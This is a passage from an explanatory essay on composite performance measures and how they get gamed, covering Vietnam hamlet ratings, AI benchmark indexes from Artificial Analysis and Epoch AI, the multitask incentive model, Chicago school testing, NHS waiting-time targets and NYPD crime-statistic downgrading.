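The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Being just below a cut-off raised the share of months with strikes over the rest of the war by only 4.4 percentage points, while the table describes a rise from zero to 26 per cent. The estimates therefore scale up the observed difference about sixfold, which assumes that each further strike does as much harm as the last. For guerrilla squads, the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points. The estimate that average bombing made a full village committee 21 points less likely cannot be right for the average village, which would then have had a 105 per cent chance of a full committee without bombing. The estimates apply to borderline hamlets, where the rating changed the planners' decision, and may not hold for the average hamlet.

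Bombing a hamlet could also make further bombing more likely. Suppose a hamlet's true score is 3.49, so its rating is a C, and planners bomb it in a month when they would have spared it as a B. Some residents join a guerrilla squad, and the village chief stops visiting. At the end of the quarter, the adviser truthfully reports both changes. The score falls, perhaps to 2.9 and later to 2.3, and the hamlet becomes a likelier target each time it drops a class. Dell and Querubin found in the data that bombing worsened security, which lowered the next rating and raised the chance of further bombing. Even if every answer in the questionnaire was accurate, a planner could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the enemy was gaining ground and the hamlet needed more bombs, because the rating described the hamlet's condition without giving the cause.

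The study also compares two ways of fighting. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam and the Army the region next to it. The Marines placed small units in villages, built schools and clinics, and preferred metrics that tracked this work. The Army relied on firepower and preferred to count enemy dead, large operations and ammunition used. Within 25 kilometres of the boundary, insurgents attacked hamlets less often on the Marines' side, and residents there had better schooling and health care. In surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the metrics, since each service chose metrics that suited its strategy.

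### What the study leaves open

Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of bombing, not the effect of having a rating system. Without HES, planners might have dropped the same bombs on other hamlets, with similar results. The study also provides little evidence about strikes on targets for which planners had detailed intelligence, because planners would have bombed those places whatever the rating. It cannot show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

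Dell and Querubin note that large changes in the HES rating followed real changes in security, and they took many of their own measures of security and government from the advisers' answers, so their study does not show that HES was worthless. Their results could be wrong if advisers had exaggerated insurgent activity to justify the bombing, or hidden it to make the bombing look successful. To check, they compared their results with military records of troop operations and surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, which gave results in the same direction. South Vietnamese officials also ran the system for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect of bombing on security in that year was statistically indistinguishable from the earlier estimate.

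There is also evidence that the data were unreliable. David Donovan, who watched advisers collect them during his tour of duty, wrote in a memoir that the advisers were overworked, filled in the forms hastily or passed them to subordinates, and inflated their answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin accept that advisers probably often rushed the forms, but doubt that they generally inflated their answers, since scores tended to get worse over the period studied.

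Dell and Querubin analysed the individual answers and the unrounded scores. The answers recorded whether a village had a guerrilla squad, a tax collector or a school, none of which a planner could learn from a rating of 3. Their use of the data therefore supports the questionnaire more than the rating. The arbitrary numbers that Yankelovich objected to were mainly the weights and cut-offs that the designers applied to the answers.

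### How two AI indexes are built

AI developers and buyers face a similar problem, because dozens of benchmarks give different impressions of the same system. Many of them turn to a composite score, a single number built by weighting and combining several measures. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

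Each s is a model's score on one component, and each w is the weight Artificial Analysis gives it. In version 4.3, from September 2026, the weights range from 5 to 15 per cent. According to the company's announcement, tests of extended, multi-step work and a general category each account for 30 per cent of the total, while coding and scientific reasoning each account for 20 per cent.

Some of the scores are simple percentages. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, gives a model 66 tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer, and a program checks the results. AA-Briefcase, which sets office work from simulated projects lasting several weeks, is harder to score. For part of the grade, other language models judge which of two submissions has the deeper analysis or the more professional presentation. Artificial Analysis combines their verdicts with the results of pass-or-fail checks to produce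 an Elo rating, using a method from chess that calculates a player's strength from wins and losses. To include this rating in the average, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25 per cent.

The company's choice to divide by 2,000 affects the index. With a weight of 15 per cent, a lead of 90 Elo points adds about 0.7 to a model's total. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add about 1.4. Neither divisor is more correct, and the conversion is similar in this way to the tables behind the hamlet ratings.

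The choice of judges also affects scores somewhat. In August 2026 the company replaced several of the language models that check answers. Most totals moved by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but one rose by 2.7 points, more than the gap that often separates leading models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index differently. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

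Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50 per cent. With an invented slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent. Epoch estimates all these values together by finding the best fit to a large table of models' benchmark results. The table can have gaps because each model needs only enough results to place it on the scale.

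Epoch's method is closer to the hamlet program than a weighted average is, since Epoch and the program both infer a hidden quality from visible results. But the hamlet program used officers' opinions about which answers to expect for secure and insecure hamlets, whereas Epoch estimates the equivalent figures from actual scores. HES did not warn planners when a score of 3 was doubtful, but Epoch's method gives a margin of error that other people can use. Vyas's *LLM Benchmark Results*, for example, combines Epoch's index with the one from Artificial Analysis and two other measures, and gives Epoch's figure less weight when its 90 per cent confidence interval is wide.

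Epoch still has to decide which benchmarks to include. If most of them test mathematics and programming, the index will mainly measure those skills. It also gives each model a single score, so a model that is excellent at code and poor at law may score the same as one that is moderately good at both.

### One model, two totals

The choice of components can change both a model's score and its lead over other models. Under version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, an early summary, described the two models' performance on this index as similar. Under version 4.3, also in September 2026, Astra scored 53 and Sol 47, although neither model had changed.

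| Version | Main changes to the tests | Astra's lead over Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Nine tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions | 0 |
| 4.2 | GPQA Diamond removed; AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, added | 4 |
| 4.3 | Harder edition of Terminal-Bench; a new test of office workflows replaces a banking test | 6 |

Both effects result from averaging. Suppose a test with a weight of 10 per cent has become so easy that Astra and Sol both score 95 per cent. It adds 9.5 points to each total and doesn't separate them. If GDP.pdf replaced it, Astra's score of 31 per cent would add 3.1 points and Sol's 27 per cent would add 2.7. Both totals would fall by more than six points, and Astra would gain 0.4 points on Sol.

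Using the test results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for the two models, it is possible to work out where most of Astra's six-point lead came from:

| Component | Weight | Astra's advantage | Points added to its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 | 1.9 |
| Office workflows | 5% | about 9 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
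| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |

Two components account for about four of the six points. The first measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted it did not know. It makes up 5 per cent of the total, which may seem far too little to a buyer who wants a model to look up facts, though one who wants a model to run software may not care about it. The total also does not show where Astra did worse. Astra fell about 45 Elo points behind Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and Sol still had the best-presented work on AA-Briefcase.

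Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it made the changes because leading models had exhausted GPQA Diamond and more private tests would make the index harder to game. It had been planning a larger revision for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Still, version 4.2 appeared on 4 September, within days of Astra's release and its unimpressive tie with Sol. If an index changes soon after a surprising result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change corrected a fault or removed an inconvenient result. There is no sign that the company set out to favour Astra, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led version 4.2 and tied with Astra in version 4.3.

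Artificial Analysis's index has had similar breaks before and since. The Decoder reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests. The newest version, 5.0.1, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. None of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 remains in the same form, and GDPval-AA, on which Astra did worse than Sol, no longer counts towards the total. Scores from different versions are therefore results on different sets of tests, even though the index has kept its name.

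### Faults shared and avoided

The most obvious fault that the AI indexes share with the hamlet rating is that very different component scores can produce the same total. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 in version 5.0. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. A model with 26 in every category would get the same total but would score twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work.

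The weights in the Intelligence Index are a matter of judgment, as they were in HES, whose managers gave the economic questions less influence between 1970 and 1971. Epoch avoids setting weights by hand, but its choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Both AI indexes use scales with no natural unit, so a hospital or law firm cannot tell from a six-point lead how many more tasks a model would complete correctly.

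Rounding is a much smaller problem for the AI indexes than it was for the hamlet ratings. Artificial Analysis often publishes totals as whole numbers, so 52.6 and 53.4 would both appear as 53, but it combines the test scores before rounding. The hamlet program rounded 19 times before combining anything. The AI indexes also lack the feedback loop that made the hamlet ratings so harmful, because a low score does not itself damage the model and lower its next score.

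The AI indexes are far more open as well. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and the results of individual tests, so a buyer who dislikes the weights can choose others and recalculate the total. The company also chooses different weights for its indexes for particular professions, based on how often each capability appears in the real tasks of that field. In the finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30 per cent, twice its weight in version 5.0.1 of the general index.

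## How effort moves to what is counted: offices, schools and hospitals

A composite score can mislead a buyer even if nobody changes their behaviour because of it. But employees usually do change their behaviour, because they know what their managers count. They shift work from unmeasured duties to measured ones, which is called effort substitution. An employee who does this may be honest and hard-working, and the figures may be accurate, so an auditor who checks only the figures will find nothing wrong.

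### Interviews, cases and monthly records

In 1956, the management scholar V. F. Ridgway reviewed examples of effort moving to what is counted in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. He thought that performance measures were useful but that managers trusted them too much because they knew too little about the side effects. In his summary of the article, the accounting professor James R. Martin describes a public employment office that judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers hurried, and very few applicants got jobs.

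Suppose an interviewer finds work for one applicant in four after a half-hour conversation, but for only one in 20 after ten minutes. In an eight-hour day, the interviewer can hold 16 long interviews and find work for four people on average, or hold 48 short ones and find work for 2.4. Switching to short interviews triples the number of interviews but cuts the number of people who find work by 40 per cent.

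Ridgway also described other kinds of neglect. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked easy cases they could finish quickly while more urgent and difficult ones waited. Factory managers with production quotas did much the same with customers' orders. Managers who wanted to set monthly production records put off repairs and maintenance. The harm from this is probably the hardest to trace, because if a machine breaks down in June after its repairs were put off in May, the breakdown lowers June's output and doesn't affect May's record.

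One remedy is to measure more things. The management writer Peter Drucker had recommended eight in 1954, including profitability, market standing, workers' attitudes and public responsibility. Ridgway objected that a list of measures leaves each manager to judge whether a gain in one area is worth a loss in another. For example, a factory manager who must improve both output and maintenance still has to decide whether to stop the line for a repair.

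A composite score gives each measure a weight, so an employee has less reason to improve one figure by letting another get worse. But Ridgway reported that a composite used by the US Air Force caused tension, low morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. He mentioned no such problems with the American Institute of Management's composite ranking of companies, though Martin points out that outsiders produced that ranking.

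Ridgway also thought a measure could do harm even when nobody's pay depends on it. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, his most quoted point is that people are likely to treat a measure as a definition of what matters in their job, even if it was introduced only for information. If so, a police department that uses crime reports only to plan its patrols may still lead its officers to neglect work that the reports don't record.

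### Rewarding A while hoping for B

In a 1975 paper, the management scholar Steven Kerr called this problem "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. Kerr also compared American soldiers in the Second World War, who could expect to go home once their side had won, with those in Vietnam, who went home at the end of a fixed tour regardless of how the war was going. He wanted organisations to reward the behaviour they hoped for.

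Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disagreed that the mismatch was a folly. They argued that modern organisations, including some that Kerr had criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police department, whatever its official purpose, may need its officers to do work that resembles social work. An organisation in that position might sensibly reward one goal and rely on its employees' commitment for the other. This is a reasonable defence if employees have that commitment, but managers can easily use it to excuse the mismatch when employees lack it.

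*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management control, makes a different criticism, aimed at Kerr's followers. It argues that accounting researchers had increasingly reduced the reward system to incentive pay and stopped examining the other ways companies influence behaviour. They therefore wrote as if measuring something and paying for it were enough to get it. By that reasoning, the employment office could fix its problem by paying interviewers for each job found instead of each interview. But they might then spend their time on applicants who would have found work anyway.

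### A model of two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives a more exact account of when rewarding one task damages another. It studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its main examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the tests.

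A simplified version needs only two tasks. Let t₁ be the effort a teacher puts into basic skills, which the test measures, and t₂ the effort she puts into creative thinking, which it does not. She gains a for each unit of t₁ and b for each unit of t₂. Since nobody can pay her for work that nobody measures, b stands for her own satisfaction in doing it. Her effort also has a cost:

Cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + g·t₁·t₂

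The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number g, which must lie between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, time spent drilling makes creative work more tiring.

The teacher adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as she gains from it. For basic skills, one more unit costs t₁ + g·t₂, and for creative thinking it costs t₂ + g·t₁. She therefore settles where

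a = t₁ + g·t₂  and  b = t₂ + g·t₁

Solving the two equations together gives

t₁ = (a − g·b) / (1 − g²)  and  t₂ = (b − g·a) / (1 − g²)

The reward a appears with a minus sign in the formula for t₂, so when g is positive, paying her more for basic skills lowers the effort she puts into creative thinking, even though she enjoys creative work as much as before.

Suppose, using invented values, that g is 0.5, b is 1, and a unit of creative teaching is worth three times as much to the children as a unit of drilling. The school then introduces a bonus that raises a from 1 to 1.6.

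| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on basic skills, t₁ | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| Effort on creative thinking, t₂ | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Total effort | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Value to the children, t₁ + 3t₂ | 2.67 | 2.27 |

Measured effort more than doubles, and the teacher works about 30 per cent harder overall, yet the children are 15 per cent worse off. A head teacher who saw only the test results and how late the teacher stayed would think the bonus had worked.

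The result depends on how the tasks interact. The same bonus has a very different effect if g is zero or negative:

| Interaction between the tasks | Creative effort before and after | Change in value to the children |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5: each makes the other harder | 0.67 to 0.27 | 15% lower |
| g = 0: no effect on each other | 1.00 to 1.00 | 15% higher |
| g = −0.5: each makes the other easier | 2.00 to 2.40 | 25% higher |

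A negative g is quite possible. Children who read fluently are easier to engage in a discussion of a story, so a teacher who works on the basics may find the creative work less tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for paying for basic skills is stronger when the tasks help each other in this way.

Effort can also move without doing any harm overall. When g is 0.5, every extra unit of drilling that the bonus produces displaces half a unit of creative teaching. If creative teaching is worth three times as much as drilling, the children gain 1 and lose 1.5. If it is worth only one and a half times as much, they gain 1 and lose 0.75, and the bonus is worth having. A critic of a target therefore needs to show that the neglected work was worth more than the work that replaced it.

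The full model also allows for chance. A class may do badly because of an illness the week before the test, and a teacher who dislikes risk will want higher pay if it varies with luck. Noisy measures are therefore a reason for smaller bonuses even when a job has only one task.

### Why so many jobs pay a fixed wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why employers use incentive pay much less than earlier theories predicted. Home renovation contracts, for example, seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and can make a house miserable to live in. In their model of this case, the builder cares only about his total effort, not how he divides it. Without a bonus, he will do a certain amount of work and split it between speed and careful workmanship as the owner asks. With even a small bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed. If the job is worthless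 without careful work, the owner does best to offer a fixed price with no bonus.

Commercial construction contracts often do include such clauses, which fits the theory, because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. The paper acknowledges another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and a deadline for the original plan would then no longer apply.

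Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King offer a similar comparison. They owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. According to the model, a franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its resale value, so the chain can safely let him keep most of the takings. A salaried manager with a large commission could raise this year's sales by letting the restaurant deteriorate. The pattern supports the model but doesn't prove it, since people who buy a franchise may differ from those who apply for a manager's job.

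The model also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another person on a fixed wage. In a school, one teacher might teach basic skills in the morning and another might teach higher-level thinking in the afternoon. This only works for tasks that can be separated. The interviewer in Ridgway's employment office, for example, could not leave listening to the applicants to someone else.

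### High-stakes tests in Chicago

Chicago was the first large urban school district in the United States to introduce a comprehensive system of rewards and penalties based on test scores. From 1996–97, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills before they could move up. Those who failed went to summer school for six weeks and then retook the test. In the autumn of 1997, about 20 per cent of third graders and 10 to 15 per cent of sixth and eighth graders had to repeat the year. The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could eventually dismiss or reassign their staff. It placed 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year.

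The economist Brian Jacob studied the results and described them for general readers in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Scores might have risen for unrelated reasons, such as a change in who lived in the city. He therefore used pupils' background, their earlier scores and trends since 1990 to predict how each year group would have done without the policy. He also compared Chicago with cities such as Cincinnati, Milwaukee and St. Louis, which had not introduced a similar system.

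Scores in Chicago and the other cities followed nearly the same path until 1996 and then diverged. By 2000, Chicago's pupils were scoring about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 would move a child from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62 per cent of it.

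Jacob then looked for signs that teachers had concentrated on what the test rewarded. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose unevenly:

| Type of mathematics question | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Number concepts | 7.1 |
| Computation | 6.8 |
| Data interpretation and estimation | about 5.5 |
| Problem-solving | 4.3 |

The Iowa test gave considerable weight to computation and number concepts, and teachers may also find these easier to teach. In reading, by contrast, pupils gained about 5 points on every type of question.

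More pupils also answered every question. Although the Iowa test had no penalty for guessing, only 58 per cent of eighth graders answered every mathematics question in 1994. By 1998 nearly 63 per cent did. But pupils also got a larger share of the questions they attempted right, and Jacob calculated that guessing explained only a small part of the improvement.

Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, checked whether Chicago pupils' gains on the Iowa test carried over to the state exam. Illinois ran its own tests in the same schools, and after 1996 these mattered much less to pupils and teachers than the Iowa test did. Jacob found that the accountability policy did not raise younger pupils' results on the state exam, and concluded that test-specific skills and pupils' effort had produced the gains on the Iowa test. Teachers had also placed more children in special education,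 made some repeat a year before they reached a grade with a promotion test, and moved away from science and social studies.

The neglect of science and social studies is the clearest case of effort substitution among these findings, because no penalty depended on either subject. Special education placements and early grade repeats can instead improve a school's average by changing which children sit the test. In his Education Next article, Jacob thought the rise in special education could explain only a small fraction of the gains.

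The state exam results are harder to interpret. The exam put more weight on problem-solving, often asked for calculations inside word problems, and allowed some questions to have several correct answers. Pupils may also have stopped trying on a test that no longer mattered, which would hold their scores down even if they had learned more. Chicago's results on the state exam were still improving in absolute terms. Jacob detected no additional gain from the policy among the younger children, but there is no sign that they became worse at the skills the state tested.

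Jacob argued that a gain can be worth having even if it does not show up on another exam. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, had written that doing better on a test's questions was "of no interest" unless it showed mastery of the whole subject. Jacob asked whether this could be true of a child who had learned to add fractions or find the main idea of a passage. He has a point if the child really did learn to add fractions. Koretz's warning matters more when someone reads the average score as a measure of mathematics in general, as in the invented school district that published an arithmetic mark under the heading "quality of education".

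### A more favourable result from American schools

The national law that followed, No Child Left Behind, required every state to test pupils in grades three to eight each year and judge schools by the results. But states set different requirements, so two similar schools could face very different pressure. A school near the pass mark in its own state might have been certain to pass or fail in another. Columbia Business School describes a study that used these differences and nationally representative samples to estimate the effects of this pressure.

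The pressure made teachers feel less secure in their jobs, and teachers without tenure in the tested grades worked longer hours than their peers. Its effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their progress in low-stakes exams in reading, mathematics and science were either neutral or positive.

The longer hours do not rule out effort substitution, because the teacher in the worked example also worked harder while neglecting creative thinking. The science result is more informative, because progress in science should have suffered if teachers had taken time from it to prepare for tests in other subjects. Chicago's experience therefore can't be generalized to every school under pressure. The results may differ because Chicago penalized pupils directly as well as schools, but the two studies also covered different places, years and exams.

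### Targets in English health care

According to *Holding accountability to account*, British governments had been attaching rewards and penalties to countable results since Margaret Thatcher's time, and Tony Blair's government went further. In the 2000s the National Health Service (NHS) in England became the best-known example. Managers had to meet numerical targets, many for waiting times, and faced serious consequences if they failed. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) described this as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compared it with Soviet planning, which had also succeeded at first.

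They identified two assumptions behind such a system: that the measured part can stand for the whole, and that it does not matter if measurement is faulty or if people game targets by meeting them in ways that defeat their purpose.

Their *British Medical Journal* article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, sorts health measures by how much they can show. A few, such as waiting times, are like dials, which give a direct reading. More are like tin openers, which reveal that something needs investigation but don't explain it. Death rates are an example, since a hospital with many deaths may be dangerous or may take the sickest patients. For an even larger part of health care, including much of its clinical quality, there were no usable data.

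A hospital that reports meeting its targets could therefore be in any of four situations. It may be doing well in everything. It may be doing well in the work that is measured and badly in the rest. It may have met the letter of the targets while defeating their purpose, or it may have missed them and hidden this in its records. Bevan and Hood argue that neither the government nor the public can tell from the reported figures which of these is true. For example, an eye clinic with a target for first appointments could meet it by postponing check-ups for existing patients, and its report would look the same as that of a clinic that had hired another doctor.

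Even waiting times are not always a reliable measure. One target required NHS family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs), to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. *Performance targets*, which summarises Bevan and Hood's argument, reports that by 2005 many GPs had stopped booking appointments more than two or three working days ahead. A patient who rang on Monday for a Friday appointment would have to ring again later in the week. The practice could then truthfully record a short wait, although she saw the doctor no sooner and had to make an extra call.

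Targets can also discourage an organisation from doing its best. Hood describes a "ratchet effect", in which managers hold back this year because a very good result would bring a tougher target next year.

### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

These examples show that gaming happened, but not whether patients were better or worse off overall. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, an account of the influence of Bevan's research, explains that the United Kingdom offers a useful comparison because its four countries had very similar health services that their governments managed differently. If waits fell much faster in England than in Scotland or Wales, the targets are a likely cause.

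Waits in England did fall. The journalist Nicholas Timmins had no doubt that "targets and terror" had worked there by making shorter waits a priority for managers. LSE reproduces the passage in a brochure about its own research. The brochure is not a neutral source, but LSE's decision to quote this verdict is notable because Bevan works there, and he and Hood had written so much about gaming.

The economist Carol Propper and her colleagues tested the claim more carefully by comparing England with Scotland, which had not adopted the same combination of targets and penalties. Long waits for hospital treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. In later work they looked for the damage the multitask model predicts, and found little sign that hospitals had neglected care that was less closely monitored or sent patients home in worse health.

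Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied a different target, which required emergency departments to treat patients and then admit, discharge or transfer them within four hours. An unusually large number of patients left just before the limit, which by itself looks like gaming. The researchers used that cluster to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, then examined what happened to the patients the target affected. Doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which cost money, but their waits were shorter and fewer died. The shorter waits seemed to explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions did.

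Death rates are a poor way to rank hospitals, for the reasons Bevan and Hood gave, but this study used them to test whether the target made similar patients more likely to survive. Death rates were not part of the target, so hospitals could not have produced the result simply by managing their waiting times.

The emergency target probably helped because the measured task, in the model's terms, was highly valuable in itself: patients benefit from shorter waits. The target could therefore distort some decisions and still do more good than harm. The two-day target for GPs was also about waiting, but a practice could meet it without seeing anyone sooner. Chicago's test measured its goal less directly, since its questions covered only a sample of what children needed to know. Teachers could raise scores on that sample without improving children's knowledge of the rest.

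A target's effect also depends on conditions when it is introduced. Waits in English hospitals were so long that almost everyone agreed on the need for change, and some hospitals could probably cut the longest waits by organising their work better, without taking time from other patients. A hospital with no such slack would have had to take staff from elsewhere. A target that works well in its first few years may therefore do more harm later, once managers have used up the easy improvements.

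### The gap in published AI results

AI developers also face several demands at once. Customers want capable models, but the public also has an interest in models that are safe, treat groups of people fairly and refuse dangerous requests. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, has reported that leading developers routinely publish results on well-known capability benchmarks but report less consistently on safety and fairness benchmarks. A buyer can therefore compare models more easily on mathematics or programming than on fairness.

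This gap is in what developers publish, so it does not show how they divide their effort between capability (t₁) and safety (t₂), which is what the model of the teacher's bonus describes. A company may run extensive safety tests and keep the results private, perhaps because they would help an attacker. It may publish results from tests of its own design, which do not count as shared benchmarks. It could also publish a score on every fairness benchmark after very little work on fairness.

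Even a correct measure of effort at one moment would not show that capability benchmarks had drawn effort away from safety, because safety work may have been scarce before those benchmarks became important. In the worked example, a larger reward for one task reduces the effort that goes into another. To find the same effect at an AI company, a researcher would need to know how much staff time and computing power went to safety before and after the rewards for high capability scores increased, and how much would have gone to safety if those rewards had not increased.

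The two kinds of work may also help each other. A model that follows instructions more accurately is more useful to customers and may be better at following a rule against giving dangerous advice. For such work, g could be negative, and pressure to raise capability scores would then also improve safety. But g is more likely to be positive where the same engineers must choose between preparing for a programming benchmark and investigating a model's harmful answers.

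## How records bend under pressure: police statistics and AI scores

Effort substitution can leave the figures accurate. Chicago's pupils, for example, did answer more questions correctly. But people under pressure may also change the record, as American officers did when they inflated body counts in Vietnam. Researchers can study such changes in more detail in police crime figures, because they can compare those figures with victim surveys and other counts that the police do not control.

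### How a crime becomes a statistic

HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, describes how a crime usually enters the police figures. A victim rings the police, and a call-handler logs an incident. In most forces, an officer then decides whether a crime took place. National rules require the police to record a crime if the reported events probably amount to one and no credible evidence contradicts the report, even if they have no suspect or too little proof for a trial. The police then put the crime in a category, such as robbery or theft. They may cancel the record later if they find verifiable information that no crime happened.

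Each of these steps leaves room for judgment. In one of the inspectorate's examples, a woman heard someone trying her patio door and scraping the lock at night. The officers recorded no crime because they could not know what the person had meant to do, but under the rules it was an attempted burglary. The same crime would be missing from the figures whether an officer misunderstood the rules or wanted fewer burglaries recorded.

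### CompStat in New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. The system combined regular crime figures with computer maps of crime locations. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, senior officers held weekly meetings where they questioned the commanders of precincts, the city's local police districts, about crime in their areas. The meetings focused on index crimes, the serious offences used to calculate the published crime rate. Many other departments copied the system. Of 166 American police agencies that answered a 2011 survey, 79 per cent used it.

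A police commander can lower burglary figures by sending patrols to the streets where burglaries are rising, or by having officers record fewer of them. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) includes retired officers' accounts of how crime records were manipulated. One recalled a commander suggesting that a burglary was really a trespass. Another described splitting a robbery into a theft and an assault, both minor offences. Others had listed thefts as lost property or lowered the value of stolen goods. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come to the station, an instruction that broke the department's own procedures.

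John Eterno, a former NYPD captain, and Eli Silverman had already sent questionnaires to 1,200 retired captains and higher-ranking officers, with help from the union that represented most of them, The New York Times reported. About 500 replied, and more than a hundred said that pressure to reduce crime every year had led some supervisors and commanders to manipulate the figures. The department disputed the findings and the method.

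The second survey, in March 2012, covered all ranks. Eterno and his colleagues e-mailed 4,069 retired officers, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770 of them. They asked whether officers personally knew of crime reports changed to make the numbers look better, and how much pressure precinct staff had felt to downgrade index crimes.

| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Knew of five or more instances | Average pressure to downgrade, from 1 to 10 |
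|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 15% | 3.8 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 13% | 4.2 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 28% | 5.6 |

Retired officers have less to fear from speaking out, and the response rate of 48 per cent was good for an e-mail survey. But some may have known of altered reports only from colleagues, and the groups are not quite comparable. Officers who retired in 1994 or later were asked to describe only the years from 1994, so one who left in 1996 was describing about two years and one who left in 2010 about sixteen. The longer period gave more chances to come across an altered report, which may explain part of the jump to 55.5 per cent, but it less easily explains why average pressure to downgrade also rose. The answers about the years before 1994 suggest that CompStat made an old practice worse, though they don't show what share of crimes the practice affected.

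### The review committee

In January 2011, Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the department's checks on its crime reports. Morganteen (2013) links the decision to Eterno and Silverman's research and to press coverage of Schoolcraft's recordings.

In July 2013, the committee called the department's audit programme "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But it also found that some precincts kept making "egregious" errors even though supervisors were supposed to check every report before it became final. The committee wrote that this could mean supervisors were not checking properly or, at worst, that they were taking part in the downgrading. It recommended regular outside reviews of the audits, and Kelly said the department would adopt its recommendations.

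Perdido 03's *Report Finds NYPD Crime Statistics Are Easily Manipulated* (2013) contains a reposted New York Times article, which noted that the committee did not directly address how often manipulation occurred. The committee examined the auditing system but did not review the original complaints. Outsiders had little chance to review them either. Years earlier, the head of a city commission against police corruption resigned after the department refused to show him its crime reports and the mayor supported the refusal.

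### Did crime in New York really fall?

The NYPD said that index crime had fallen by nearly 80 per cent since 1990, but 58 per cent of the officers in the 2012 survey were not confident that this was true. The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* contrasts their doubts with the work of the criminologist Franklin Zimring, who argued that the fall was real. Zimring relied on records that the police could not easily change, such as health officials' counts of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars. Insurers have no reason to improve the police department's figures, and these records also showed a very large fall.

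Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose the police recorded 100 index crimes in 1990, when they hid none, and record 20 today. If they now hide a third of index crimes, the true number is 30 and crime has fallen by 70 per cent. If they hide half, the true number is 40 and crime has fallen by 60 per cent. For the whole decline to be false, they would have to hide 80 of every 100 crimes.

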